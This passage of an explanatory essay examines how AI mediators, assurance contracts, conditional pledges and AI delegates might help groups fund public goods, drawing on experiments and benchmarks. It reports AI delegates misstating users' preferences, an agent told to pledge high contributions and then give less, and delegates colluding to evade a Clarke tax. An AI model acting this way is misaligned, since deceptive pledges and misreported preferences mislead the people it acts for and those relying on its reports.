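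Both kinds of talk in Namibia worked mainly among people who were not already close friends or relatives, which is encouraging for larger populations, where most people are not close. But the villagers talked face to face. A resident who reads an AI mediator's fair summary of other people's views might feel part of the street, but he would miss most of what happens in a conversation.

Text can preserve some of this effect. Hoenow and Pourviseh cite a study by Kurzban in which people cooperated more after exchanging computer messages about unrelated subjects. They also report that richer media, such as phone and video calls, tend to help more than written messages. In a four-person game that He and colleagues describe, communication helped only when the players could see each other. A tool that drafted residents' statement and then let them meet on video might therefore increase contributions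 to the fund more than one that replaced the meeting.

### Groups with an AI member

People might cooperate less when a machine takes part, whether or not it mediates. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut studied this with 236 people in an online public goods game in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (2026). Each group had three people and a scripted bot, which the researchers described to some groups as an AI and to others as a human. The bot always gave everything, always gave nothing, or matched the group's previous average.

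Each of the four players had 100 tokens in each of ten rounds. Every token a player gave became 1.5 tokens, which the four shared equally, so the giver got back 0.375 tokens. After each round, players saw only the group's total. Contributions began at roughly 40 to 50 tokens and fell to between 30 and 40.

The label made almost no difference. Contributions in the AI groups were 0.4 tokens lower than in the human groups, and a statistical test ruled out a difference of more than 5 tokens. People responded to what the group had given in the previous round, as conditional cooperators would. The bot's behaviour also made little difference, perhaps because the players saw only the combined total of its contribution and two other people's.

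These results are less precise than they look. The main model accounted for differences between individuals but not for the influence that members of the same group have on one another. The researchers also added the test for equal contributions after registering their plan. Forty-four participants doubted that their group was as described, but excluding them did not materially change the result.

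Mutzner and colleagues didn't let the players talk, so their experiment cannot show how an AI mediator affects promises or trust. It suggests that people won't stop cooperating just because one member of the group is a machine. The researchers contrast this with an experiment by Makovi and colleagues, in which people cooperated less when they believed that all their partners were machines. Rewards and punishment together closed the gap, but punishment alone did not.

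### Larger groups and greater dangers

Even large laboratory groups are much smaller than a town. The main experiments described here used groups of two, four or eight, so we can't use Balliet's finding that talk helped more in larger groups to predict what would happen in a town of 10,000. If each resident spent two minutes getting to know every other, as the Amsterdam pairs did, it would take each of them 333 hours. AI can summarise what 10,000 people wrote, but it can't make a resident feel that they have met the other 9,999 face to face.

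The money was often trivial too. In Mutzner and colleagues' experiment, 100 tokens were worth less than seven pence. The Namibian villagers had more at stake, earning more than a local day's wage on average, and talk still helped them. But they were deciding how much to keep of the money researchers had just given them. A family that has to take the lawyer's fee out of its savings may find it easier to break its promise.

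None of these participants risked arrest, dismissal or injury by cooperating. Someone who keeps a promise that costs €4 might break it if police were waiting at the plant's gate. Under such threats, talking could itself be dangerous, because an informer could overhear a promise made in front of neighbours and report it.

Ostrom's field research shows that people can sustain agreements when their livelihoods depend on them. In a study of 229 irrigation systems in Nepal, farmer-run systems generally performed better than government-run ones. The farmers met every year and talked informally in between, but they also appointed monitors and punished people who broke the rules. Talk was part of their success, but these cases can't show how much it would have achieved alone.

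A Colombian experiment that Ostrom describes compared talk with an outside rule more directly. People who depended on local resources played a harvesting game. Those in five villages could discuss it face to face, while those in five other villages had a harvest limit and a penalty for exceeding it, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round. Players under the rule harvested more than those who could talk. A weakly enforced outside rule may therefore be a poor replacement for conversation, although a higher chance of inspection could have changed the result.

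### How to test an AI mediator

None of these experiments put an AI mediator between a group and a costly choice. Offering people the street's $20 choice after a mediated discussion, in the version where every dollar helps, would show whether they contribute more. To find out why, researchers could first assign groups of ten at random to five conditions:

1. The members don't communicate.
2. They read each other's written opinions about whether to give.
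3. An AI mediator writes a statement about giving, and they endorse it anonymously.
4. They use the same mediator, then each writes a named promise that the others can read and answer.
5. They talk face to face for as long as the mediated discussion takes.

Everyone would then decide privately how much to give. Before they decided, the researchers would pay them to guess how much the others would give. The guesses would help the researchers tell whether people gave more because they trusted the others to give or because they felt a stronger duty to give.

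If the mediator had as large an effect as written messages usually do (d = 0.46), the researchers would need about 74 people in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. That assumes everyone decides independently, but people who have just deliberated together tend to behave alike. If the correlation between group members' gifts were 0.3, each condition would need about 274 people, or 28 groups of ten. All five conditions would need 1,400 people, about a quarter as many as took part in the Habermas Machine experiments.

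If people give because they made promises to each other, the groups with named promises should give nearly as much as those that met face to face. The groups that only endorsed a statement anonymously should give little more than those that read each other's opinions. If anonymous endorsement alone raised gifts substantially, agreement would reduce free-riding more than most experiments on talk would lead us to expect.

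## Turning agreement into conditional and enforceable commitments

Nobody could enforce the promises in those experiments, so people who kept them did so out of conscience or trust. A contract can also change what a resident gains by not contributing. The contract that best suits a dispersed group is a conditional commitment, a binding promise to contribute if and only if enough others do.

### Removing the fear of a wasted contribution

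Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, likewise separates the coordination problem from free-riding. He imagines a town that must build a dike before a flood. Everyone refuses on principle to free-ride, but nobody knows this about the others. The town may still flood, because even these people won't work on a dike they think won't be finished.

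An assurance contract addresses the fear that a contribution will be wasted because too few others contribute. People pledge money, and the organiser collects it only if the pledges reach a target, as on many crowdfunding sites. Suppose the residents' lawsuit costs $700 in total and is worth $100 to each of the ten. An organiser asks each of them for $80 and promises to collect nothing unless all ten sign. A resident who signs cannot lose, because he gains $20 if everybody signs and keeps his money if anybody refuses.

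But he may not sign. If he expects even one neighbour to refuse, he expects to end up with the same amount whether he signs or not. If signing takes any trouble, such as a walk to the town hall, he does better to stay at home. His neighbours can reason the same way about him, so nobody signing is also a stable outcome. Lowering the target makes the contract less fragile but brings back free-riding, as in the version of the lawsuit that needs only six contributors.

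### Paying the signers if the contract fails

Tabarrok's solution, which he called a dominant assurance contract, is to pay a bonus to everyone who signed if too few people sign. In *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), he presented it as an answer to Hume's claim that a thousand people could never drain a meadow without a government. His ten-person example there is similar to the one here, and Kling quotes it in *High Fixed Costs and Public Goods*.

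Suppose the organiser keeps the price at $80 and still requires all ten signatures, but promises to pay each signer $5 if the contract fails. The table shows what one resident gains.

| What the other nine do | He signs | He refuses |
|---|---|---|
| All nine sign | +$20 | $0 |
| Eight or fewer sign | +$5 | $0 |

Signing is better in both rows, so he should sign no matter what he expects his neighbours to do. Game theorists call such a choice dominant. All ten sign, and the organiser collects $800, pays the lawyer $700 and keeps $100 without ever paying a bonus. Tabarrok compares the bonus offer to a promise to repay bank depositors in full, which can prevent a bank run and so never has to be kept.

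The contract needs both the unanimity rule and the bonus. Because all ten residents must sign, a single refusal makes the scheme fail, so nobody can free-ride. The bonus gives residents a reason to sign even if they are sure the scheme will fail.

An organiser without competitors could charge each signer almost $100. Tabarrok expects rivals to push the price down to $70, a tenth of the cost. He limits his claim to goods that come in one obvious size, such as a bridge or a dike. A lawsuit fits fairly well, since an incomplete one is of little use.

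### Nine signatures or ten

A requirement that everyone sign is hard to meet, so the organiser might require only nine signatures. Nine payments total $720, which still covers the lawyer's fee.

| How many of the other nine sign | He signs | He refuses |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | +$20 | +$100 |
| Exactly eight | +$20 | $0 |
| Seven or fewer | +$5 | $0 |

Signing is no longer the dominant strategy, because a resident who expects all his neighbours to sign now does better by refusing and benefits from the suit without contributing. In the stable outcomes, exactly nine people sign, and any of the ten could be the one who doesn't.

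Tabarrok points out that the group gets its public good in all these outcomes, and that anyone who expects failure still wants to sign for the bonus. This improves on an ordinary assurance contract, but it doesn't determine who gets to benefit without paying. If every resident signs with the same probability, they are indifferent between signing and refusing only when that probability is about 78 per cent. At least nine people then sign only 32 per cent of the time. After paying bonuses, the organiser loses about $11 on average, so he would do better not to make the offer.

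If the organiser goes back to requiring ten signatures, a single resident who refuses to sign, perhaps because he hates lawyers, can stop the suit. If the other nine sign, the contract fails and the organiser pays them $5 each, $45 in total, instead of earning $100. The nine also miss out on a suit that was worth $900 to them.

A resident who only pretends to be stubborn can exploit this. The organiser gains $145 from the last signature, so the holdout could demand almost that much to sign. The contract works only if the organiser can convincingly refuse to bargain. The chemical firm could also stop the suit cheaply by paying one resident a little more than the $20 he would gain from it.

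These risks grow with the group. In a town of 10,000 on the same terms, the organiser would earn $100,000 if everyone signed and lose almost $50,000 if one person refused. He would lose money on average if each resident had more than about a one-in-9,000 chance of refusing. Tabarrok notes that the bonus can be very small, as long as it outweighs the trouble of signing. A small bonus would protect the organiser, but the town would still lose its lawsuit if anyone refused.

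The difficulty disappears if the organiser can keep people who don't sign from using the good, which is possible for a toll bridge but not for clean air. Signing is then a dominant strategy whatever the target, because people who refuse get nothing.

### Why hardly anyone is pivotal in a large group

So far we have assumed that the organiser knows the suit is worth $100 to each resident. In practice, only the resident knows what it is worth to him, and he has a reason to understate it. In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) studied a yes-or-no decision that requires everyone's agreement, where each person privately knows how much he stands to gain or lose. They proved that, under very mild conditions, the chance that the group approves a worthwhile proposal falls towards zero as the group grows. The proof requires people's values to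 be independent of one another.

The reason is that one person's answer rarely decides the outcome in a large group. A resident who would gain $150 from the suit can claim that he would gain $20 and ask to pay accordingly. Only the risk that his answer will prevent the suit might deter him, and that risk is serious on a street of ten people but almost negligible in a town of 10,000.

We can use Tabarrok's own analysis to put numbers on this. Suppose each resident is equally likely to value the suit at any amount from $0 to $200, and that the suit costs $70 per resident. The average value is $100 per resident, so in a large town the suit is almost certainly worth its cost. The organiser doesn't know who values it highly, so he offers everyone the same contract and chooses the price, bonus and target.

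Tabarrok shows that the organiser's expected takings, after bonuses, are the product of the target, the chance that the number of signatures exactly matches it, and the value of the suit to the least keen signer. When the match is exact, and only then, every signer knows that the suit depends on him and so treats it like something he has to buy. Given these values, the organiser does best with a target of about half the residents.

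| Residents | Cost of the suit | Chance of an exact match | Most the organiser can expect to collect | Highest chance that the suit goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $700 | 24% | $129 | 18% |
| 100 | $7,000 | 8% | $400 | 6% |
| 10,000 | $700,000 | 0.8% | $3,990 | 0.6% |

The last column divides what the organiser can collect by the cost of the suit. If the suit went ahead more often than this ratio, he would expect to pay the lawyer more than he collected. The town is a hundred times as large as the group of 100 and its legal bill is a hundred times as high, but the organiser can collect only ten times as much. *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, a LessWrong post, also doubts that these contracts can raise much where it is hard to find many people who value the good above some minimum.

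Mailath and Postlewaite's result applies to far more than this one contract. In Dixit and Olson's argument, the problem arises when people decide whether to join a bargain, whereas here it arises among people who have already joined, because they keep information private.

In one of their examples, everyone knows that saying yes would be efficient and knows that the others know it, yet the chance of a yes still goes to zero. A consensus tool that got 10,000 residents to endorse "the lawsuit is worth what it costs" would bring them only to the point where that example starts, and they would still have to find out who should pay how much.

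The result assumes that people pursue only their own interests and that nobody can be made to pay. It doesn't apply to a town that can tax every home $70, though some residents will then pay more than the suit is worth to them. An organiser could also rely on evidence that residents can't easily disguise, such as how far each home is from the plant. The LessWrong post suggests that very capable AI might make these contracts more useful by predicting what people value. This would address the source of the problem, because the proof depends on people being able to hide what they value.

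### Refund bonuses in the laboratory

Experiments with refund bonuses have gone better than these calculations suggest. In *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021), groups of ten students raised money for shared projects. Each project needed 300 experimental dollars and was worth a random amount between 20 and 100 to each student, who knew only their own amount. Students had two minutes to pledge, could pledge more than once and could see the running total. If the group missed the target, students got their pledges back and, in some conditions, a bonus of 20 per cent on either all their pledges or only those made in the first minute.

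| | No bonus | Bonus on all pledges | Bonus on early pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects funded | 43.5% | 60.5% | 67.0% |
| Average shortfall when a project failed | 86 | 29 | 50 |
| Students who gave nothing to failed projects | 22% | 8% | 8% |
| Students who gave nothing to funded projects | 9% | 7% | 5% |

Both bonuses raised the success rate, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance. Judging from the figures, though, a failed project cost about 40 experimental dollars in bonuses when only early pledges qualified, compared with about 54 when all pledges did. Cason and colleagues conclude that bonuses can pay for themselves even after allowing for the failures.

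The bonuses worked largely by getting people started. Without one, groups that began slowly tended to give up. Groups with the early bonus had pledged an average of 234 of the 300 by the halfway point, compared with about 165 in the other conditions, and they kept giving in the second minute, when pledges no longer earned a bonus. The researchers attribute this to conditional cooperation.

A third of the projects still failed under the better bonus, although every project was worth funding. One reason is that the target could be reached without everyone's money. Once the total was close enough, a single student could have profited by making up the rest, but each could wait for someone else to do it. Success rates also fell as the sessions went on, because students increasingly waited until the last few seconds to contribute.

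Other conditions in the experiments also favoured the bonus. The projects were worth twice their cost on average, while the suit in the table above is worth less than one and a half times its cost. The researchers paid the bonuses, so no organiser had to risk his own money. Fifty experimental dollars were worth one US dollar, so a student who paid 30 towards a project gave up 60 cents. Tabarrok reports in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) that the experiments "work!", and they do as a test of behaviour in a small group, but they don't show how to raise $700,000 from a town.

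An organiser who offers a bonus may also signal that his project is good. *Signaling Quality* (2024), by the same three researchers, studied entrepreneurs who knew whether their projects were good and investors who had only hints. Offering a bonus is riskier for an entrepreneur with a bad project, because he is more likely to miss his target and owe the money. In the experiment, entrepreneurs offered bonuses more than twice as often for good projects as for bad ones, and investors backed projects with bonuses at more than three times the rate of those without. Residents who can't judge a legal case might reasonably trust an organiser more if he puts up his own money.

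### Promises that depend on other people's promises

Refund bonuses suit projects with a fixed target. Where every dollar helps, the residents could instead make their contributions conditional on what others give. Reischmann (2015), in *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*, tested this with 195 people in groups of five. In each of 20 rounds, everyone had ten points to keep or give, and each gift of ten points gave six points to every member of the group. Givers got back only six of their ten points, so everyone had an incentive to free-ride unless their gift led others to give.

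In some groups, each person chose whether to give. In the others, each person either refused to give or set the minimum number of others, from zero to four, who had to give for them to give too. A computer then found the largest set of people who could all give without breaking anyone's condition, and collected their points. For example, if three people each required at least two others to give and the remaining two refused, the computer would collect points from those three.

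Participants in the Hong Kong or Polis examples could have written the same sentence about a protest and still stayed at home. Here, the computer enforced what people wrote. The table shows how often people contributed during the last ten rounds.

| | Simple choice | Conditional promises |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone benefits from gifts, and all know it | 60% | 93% |
| Each person has a one-in-five chance of not benefiting | 53% | 81% |

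The lower row counts only the people who benefited. Reischmann and Oechssler later published the experiment, along with a theory of why the mechanism works, in *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (2018). They stress that people can choose a risk-free condition.

In the version of the street example where every dollar helps, the promise "I will give if at least three others do" is safe in this sense, because four givers each end with more than the $20 they started with. But a safe condition may do nothing to stop free-riding. If all ten neighbours make this promise, they all pay and each ends with $60. If one of them refuses instead, the other nine conditions are still met, so his neighbours pay and he ends with $74.

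A stricter condition would stop him from free-riding. If everyone says "only if all nine others do", his refusal cancels every payment and leaves him with $20. But any other member's refusal would do the same, as it would under the ten-signature contract. Reischmann's groups often settled somewhere between the looser condition and this one. Reischmann counts an outcome as efficient if four or five members give, so a group with one permanent free-rider could still qualify.

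People took time to learn to use the conditions. Giving was about equally common under both systems in the early rounds, and conditional promises led to more giving mainly in the second half. When some members might not benefit, cooperation broke down badly near the end, partly because one person's attempt to free-ride could cancel everybody's gifts. A lawsuit happens once, so the residents would get no practice rounds with real money. A tool could let them revise their conditions for a week before the promises became binding, but the experiment didn't test that.

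### What AI could add

None of these designs requires AI, since a website can count signatures and hold deposits. But AI might make it practical to write and enforce contracts that are too small or too complicated to be worthwhile today. The research group Forethought describes several AI tools for this in *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026). They are proposals for people to build on, and their benefits are untested.

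In automated negotiation, each party tells a neutral AI system in confidence what it wants, either directly or through an AI delegate. The system then looks for a deal that all of them would accept. For the street, it could suggest a price, a target and a bonus, or find that two residents would rather collect air samples than pay.

An AI arbitrator would read the contract and ask the parties to confirm its interpretation before they sign. If they later disagreed, it would gather documents, hear each side, explain its decision and release money from escrow, an account that neither side controls. The losing party could pay for a further review, including one by human auditors, and could ultimately go to court. Arbitration with escrow could matter a good deal for small pledges, because suing a neighbour over $80 isn't worthwhile. Unless the residents deposit their money in advance, the organiser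 has no practical way to enforce the contract.

Confidential monitoring would help with promises that a deposit can't cover. An AI auditor would examine private records, answer only the questions both sides had agreed on, and then delete the data. It could confirm that the lawyer did the work, or that each volunteer put in ten hours, without showing the whole street everyone's messages.

Forethought's writers are frank about the obstacles:

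- Current systems can't offer the fairness and neutrality that high-stakes arbitration needs, and they struggle with conflicting evidence about events in the physical world. People will also want a lot of proof before they let software decide anything important to them.
- An arbitrator's decision is useful only if courts will enforce it or the contract can carry it out automatically. The writers aren't sure how hard this will be.
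- Businesses have commercial reasons to adopt these tools, while governments and whole societies have weaker ones. By default, the tools may help wealthy users first and leave the largest groups behind.
- Tools that help people make secret deals can also help companies fix prices, criminals organise, or a small group plot a coup.

Adoption concerns matter most for the residents. The firm can buy a negotiating system this year and use it alone, but the residents gain little from one until most of them use it. Someone has to pay for it and persuade them to join, which is a smaller version of the free-rider problem they started with.

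Better enforcement also leaves Mailath and Postlewaite's problem unsolved, because an arbitrator can enforce a contract only against residents who signed it. According to the sketches, an AI mediator can't always make honesty the best strategy, since theory implies that parties will sometimes gain by misstating what they want. The goal is to make such cases rare or hard to spot. That may be good enough for an agreement among ten residents, but it is a weak basis for charging 10,000 residents.

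### Statements and pledges by AI companies

AI companies went from endorsement to something closer to commitment in the second half of 2026. In July, more than 1,100 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which notes that each company is under pressure not to slow down alone and asks the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development together. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that such tools may be needed. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the idea, but as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, the letter did not call for a pause, and nobody who signed had to do anything afterwards. In September, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised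 to match it. These pledges required more of the companies, and Anthropic has begun to carry out its own. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, received company hardware, office space and the right to publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that they fall short of the access Altman promised. Neither company made its pledge conditional on the other's, and neither can enforce the other's promise, because each company's arrangements are with its evaluators. The pledges also don't commit either company to slow down. If the companies ever agree to do that together, each will need some way to check on the other, and evaluators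 with this kind of access could provide it.

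## AI delegates that know people's preferences and act for them

Even a good contract depends on residents to read it, judge the case and say honestly what winning is worth to them. An AI delegate is an agent that learns one person's wishes and deliberates, bargains or commits on that person's behalf. It could take over some of this work, and Krier imagines everyone having one. A delegate might make it easier to take part, reveal how much its owner values the suit, or bind the owner to pay, and it could do any one of these without the others.

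### Free-riding on deliberation

Careful deliberation is itself a public good. Suppose a resident would have to spend an evening he values at $20 reading about the lawsuit, and what he learns would improve the group's decision by $3 for each of the ten residents. The residents would gain $30 in total, but he would gain only $3, so he is better off staying uninformed and relying on neighbours who have done the reading. If all ten reason this way, they may endorse a plan that none of them has examined.

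A delegate can solve this free-rider problem. If it does the reading and takes only a dollar's worth of the resident's time, his $3 share of the benefit is reason enough to use it, even if he is no more public-spirited than before.

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where AI agents join discussions for their users. A user talks to an agent, which keeps notes on the user's views. At intervals the user sets, the agent looks through the open discussions and joins those where it judges its notes sufficient. It writes an opinion for the user, may propose a group statement, and ranks the statements that other agents have proposed. The platform chooses the winning statement from these rankings by the Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine also uses. When an agent adds a new statement, the software puts it in the middle of everyone else's ranking until their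 agents next look at the discussion. Users can correct anything their agent has done, and a weekly email shows them the action that a language model rates as most likely to misrepresent them.

By May 2026 the platform's 159 agents had produced 2,404 opinions in 140 deliberations. Most users spent very little time on each discussion, but their agents' opinions were suspiciously alike. Low and colleagues scored the similarity of opinions within each deliberation, with 1 as the maximum. The average was 0.745 for opinions that agents wrote alone and 0.649 when the agent had first interviewed its user about the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 agents working alone began their opinions with the same four words. Similarity was no lower, at 0.747, for agents that users ran on their own software, and longer notes about a user didn't make an opinion more distinctive. These results suggest that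 the agents were partly giving a language model's usual answer instead of their users' answers.

The evidence is thin, since only 33 opinions followed a topic interview. Similar opinions can also be accurate if the users agree. But a false consensus could harm the street's residents. If ten delegates all write that the lawsuit deserves support, each resident may expect the other nine to pay, even though those neighbours never held that view.

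Users could prevent this by checking what their agents write, but few do. Of the 91 people whose agents had submitted opinions through the platform's own software, eight had ever revised one. Some of the rest may have had nothing to correct. But checking also takes a user's own time and makes the group's result only slightly more accurate, so users may now be leaving the supervision of agents to others, as they once did with deliberation.

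Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement. Two language models rated each statement from 1 to 5 on how well it represented the agents' views and how easily a policymaker could act on it. To score 4 for practicality, a statement must name who will act and on what terms. The platform's method produced the most representative statements, but the two judges gave them only 2.2 and 1.5 for practicality. Statements from a model instructed to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. One judge rated these much less representative than the platform's statements, but the other rated them nearly as representative, so the two aims may conflict less than the researchers conclude. Residents who need a statement naming who pays would have some reason to ask for the specific version.

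Delegates don't make the lawsuit cheaper, and even after they agree on a perfect plan, each resident still gains $14 by keeping his $20. He may even feel less obliged to pay than if he had taken part himself. In the experiments on talk, people kept promises they had made in person, but a resident whose agent endorsed the fund for him has made no promise himself. Peixoto has a related worry about AI that tells citizens when and where to act. He expects it to produce bursts of activity that fade when the prompts stop and leave no relationships of trust. The Hong Kong experiment gives his worry some support, because the students whom researchers had paid to march kept marching a year later only if many of their classmates had gone too.

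### Why people understate what a good is worth

Making deliberation easier also doesn't reveal what each resident would be willing to pay. Mailath and Postlewaite argue that this hidden information makes voluntary agreement very unlikely in a large group.

Three residents are considering a lawsuit that would cost $60. It is worth $50 to Ana, $25 to Ben and $5 to Carl, or $80 in total, so they should sue. If they split the bill in proportion to the values they report, Ana would pay $37.50 if everyone reported honestly. She could cut her bill to $30 by claiming that the suit is worth only $30 to her. But if Ben also understates his value, claiming $15, the reported total is only $50 and the suit doesn't happen.

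In 1971 the economist Edward Clarke proposed a tax that removes the temptation to understate. The three residents split the $60 equally, so each reports a net value, which is what the suit is worth to them minus $20. They sue if the net values total more than zero. Anyone whose report changes the decision then pays a tax equal to what the change costs the others.

| | Value | Net value | Net value to the other two | Tax | Final gain |
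|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $50 | +$30 | −$10 | $10 | +$20 |
| Ben | $25 | +$5 | +$15 | $0 | +$5 |
| Carl | $5 | −$15 | +$35 | $0 | −$15 |

The net values total $20, so the suit goes ahead. Without Ana, the other two would have dropped it, because together they lose $10 by suing. She is therefore pivotal and pays a $10 tax. The suit would still have gone ahead without Ben or without Carl, so neither pays a tax.

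Ana does best by reporting honestly because her tax depends only on what the others report. If she reports a lower net value and the suit still goes ahead, she still pays $10. If she reports less than $10, the suit fails and she loses her $20 gain. Carl could stop the suit by claiming it would cost him more than $35, but he would then be pivotal and owe a $35 tax, which is much worse than losing $15.

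Carl loses $15 even though everyone has been honest, so he would leave if he could. Ana and Ben would then have to pay $30 each. That is more than the suit is worth to Ben, so he would leave too, and Ana would not pay $60 alone for something worth $50 to her. The suit is worth $80 to the three of them together, but it again goes unfunded, because people can leave rather than because they lie.

Ana's $10 also has to go to somebody outside the group. If Ben and Carl shared it, each could receive more by exaggerating his objections.

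Delegates would create a further problem, because the tax depends on people not making side deals. If Ben reports a net value of $16 instead of $5, Ana is no longer pivotal and owes no tax, while Ben still pays nothing extra. Ana's delegate could offer Ben's delegate $5 to report the higher value. The low-effort private bargaining that Krier hopes for would make such deals easy to find.

Delegates may also misreport preferences when honesty would serve their owners. The Clarke tax is one of a family of rules called Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanisms. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) tests one of these rules in an auction and finds that truthfulness depends on the model. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) reports that models from four families all misstated their preferences in a standard procedure for matching students to places, although honest rankings were the best strategy. *The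 Deterministic Horizon* (2026) goes further, claiming that the guarantee of honesty breaks down altogether for language models because the value a model reports can change with its prompt. This may be less serious for the residents than it sounds, because Ana has her own view of what clean air is worth to her, whatever her delegate's prompt says. The practical danger is that the delegate reports that value wrongly.

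### Evidence that people can't easily fake

An ideal rule for funding a public good would produce it whenever it is worth its cost, make honesty the best strategy, cover its own costs and leave nobody worse off for taking part. Economists have proved that no rule can do all four if it relies only on what people report. *Using Neural Measures of Economic Value* (Krajbich et al., 2009) adds evidence from brain scans to get round this limit.

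The researchers scanned ten people over 50 rounds. In each round they told the person that an abstract public good had either a low value to him ($0 to $2) or a high one ($8 to $10). The good cost $5 for each member of his group. A program guessed from his brain activity which value he had just seen. He then reported "low" or "high", and his tax was higher if his report didn't match the guess.

This works even with a weak signal. Suppose the program is right 60 per cent of the time, and Ana could save $5 by claiming a low value. The group gives her a $12 rebate if her report matches the program's guess and charges her $18 if it doesn't. If she is honest, the rebates and charges cancel out on average. If she lies, she gets the rebate only 40 per cent of the time and loses an average of $6, which is more than the $5 she saves. If the program were right 90 per cent of the time, a rebate of 70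 cents and a charge of $6.30 would be enough.

The program in the experiment was right 56 per cent of the time, slightly better than chance. The researchers had told participants to expect about 60 per cent, and participants reported their values honestly about 98 per cent of the time. Their groups achieved 93 per cent of the gains possible if everyone's value were public. In theory, the best rules without brain data would achieve 23 per cent, but the researchers didn't test those rules on a comparison group.

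These results are far from showing that the method would work for a public good such as clean air. The researchers chose the values themselves and used only two, which were far apart. In *The Measurement of Subjective Value and Its Relation to Contingent Valuation*, Khaw, Grab and colleagues (2015) asked people to value real environmental proposals and found that the stated values did not correlate with brain activity. Krajbich and his colleagues also acknowledge that large random charges would put off people who dislike risk.

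But they point out that the signal doesn't have to come from a brain scan. In his doctoral thesis, Krajbich proved more generally that any informative signal of value can overcome the impossibility. An AI delegate might have a much better signal than a scanner provides. If Ana has spent months asking her assistant about inhalers, air purifiers and houses in other towns, those questions are good evidence that she values clean air highly.

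The signal would have to differ between residents, and the uniform opinions on Habermolt cast some doubt on whether it would. Delegates that fall back on a language model's usual answer would report the same value for Ana and Carl. The signal would also have to be hard to fake. Users of Habermolt can edit their agent's notes whenever they like, which protects them from misrepresentation, but the more control people have over their delegates, the less a group can rely on the delegates' information. If the notes set Ana's tax, she could delete the inhalers from them, report a low value, and collect the rebate as well as saving the $5.

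Krajbich's rules also need a body, such as a local council, that can charge every household and require delegates to disclose what they know. The rules are voluntary only in the sense that people expect to gain compared with having no good and paying no tax. Nobody in the experiment could stay out and still enjoy the good, but Ana can, since she breathes the same air whether or not she joins. A delegate loyal to her would advise her to stay out or keep quiet about the inhalers. The council's charge would be a tax, though the delegates' information could make it fairer than charging every home the same amount, because Carl would no longer pay $20 for something worth $5 to him. The residents would have to trust the council with a record of how much each of them wanted to fight the firm.

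### Whether delegates contribute

In the street example, a delegate that tries to maximise its owner's money will withhold the owner's $20. A resident who would have paid anyway can tell his delegate to pay, but the delegate makes free-riding more efficient for a resident who would have done it anyway.

Delegates' promises to each other don't help much by themselves. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) describes a game in which six AI agents publicly pledged contributions before each of eight rounds. Each token given returned 0.3 tokens to every agent, the same rate as on the street. The researchers told one agent, Claude Opus 4.7, to promise high contributions and give less, and it did so in every round. A selfish owner could give a delegate the same instruction, though this result isn't evidence that models break promises unprompted.

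Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested what does make self-interested AI agents cooperate. They told six language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, to earn as many points as possible for themselves in four games. One was a public goods game for three players, in which each point given became 1.5 points that all three shared equally. Then the researchers added different arrangements to the games:

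- With repetition, the same players met again and remembered recent rounds.
- With reputation, players kept changing partners but could see how each new partner had behaved.
- With a common agent, players could hand over their decision to a program that had announced in advance what it would do. The researchers call this a mediator, although it makes decisions instead of drafting statements.
- With contracts, players agreed on payments to one another that depended on what each of them did.

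In the table, 0 per cent means that the models earned what they would if nobody cooperated, and 100 per cent means that they earned what they would if everybody did. The last two columns convert average scores in the public goods game to this scale, and the scores in the final column come from a simulation in which users gradually switch to whichever models earn more.

| Arrangement | All four games | Public goods game | Public goods game after users switch |
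|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 3% | 0% |
| Reputation | 23–32% | 10–17% | Not measured |
| Repetition | 59% | 33% | 99% |
| Common agent | 70% | 47% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 88% | 100% |

Without contracts, a common agent or repetition, competition between delegates removes what little cooperation there was, because users abandon the models that contribute. With any of these arrangements, competition raises cooperation to almost 100 per cent. Delegates that pursue only their owners' interests can therefore contribute to a public good if the rules make contributing the profitable choice.

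The models cooperated less when they could also see how their partners' earlier partners had behaved. This is surprising, given Peixoto's high hopes for public records of who has contributed. People may respond to such records differently, since they can feel shame.

The contracts were tested under ideal conditions, with free and perfect enforcement and only two or three players who had to accept the terms. The models wrote the contracts themselves, and not every model did well with them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points in the public goods game with contracts, less than the 1 point that each player gets when nobody contributes, while a small Qwen model averaged 1.78. Claude's results varied widely, so its exact average means little, but Tewolde and colleagues describe the model as sometimes overly nice. An owner would need some protection against a delegate that signs bad deals.

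### Newer models and the effect of instructions

Tewolde and colleagues summarise two studies from 2025, one by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues and one by Li and Shirado, as finding that models trained to reason step by step cooperated less and free-rode more than others. This seemed to show that smarter delegates would be more selfish. In newer tests, however, recent models defected almost every time with or without reasoning. Only the older GPT-4o often cooperated, and even it free-rode about 80 per cent of the time in the public goods game.

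Other recent tests found far more generous behaviour. Human contributions in a repeated public goods game typically fall over time, but *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that seven of eleven models gave more at the end of such a game than at the start, and only one gave less.

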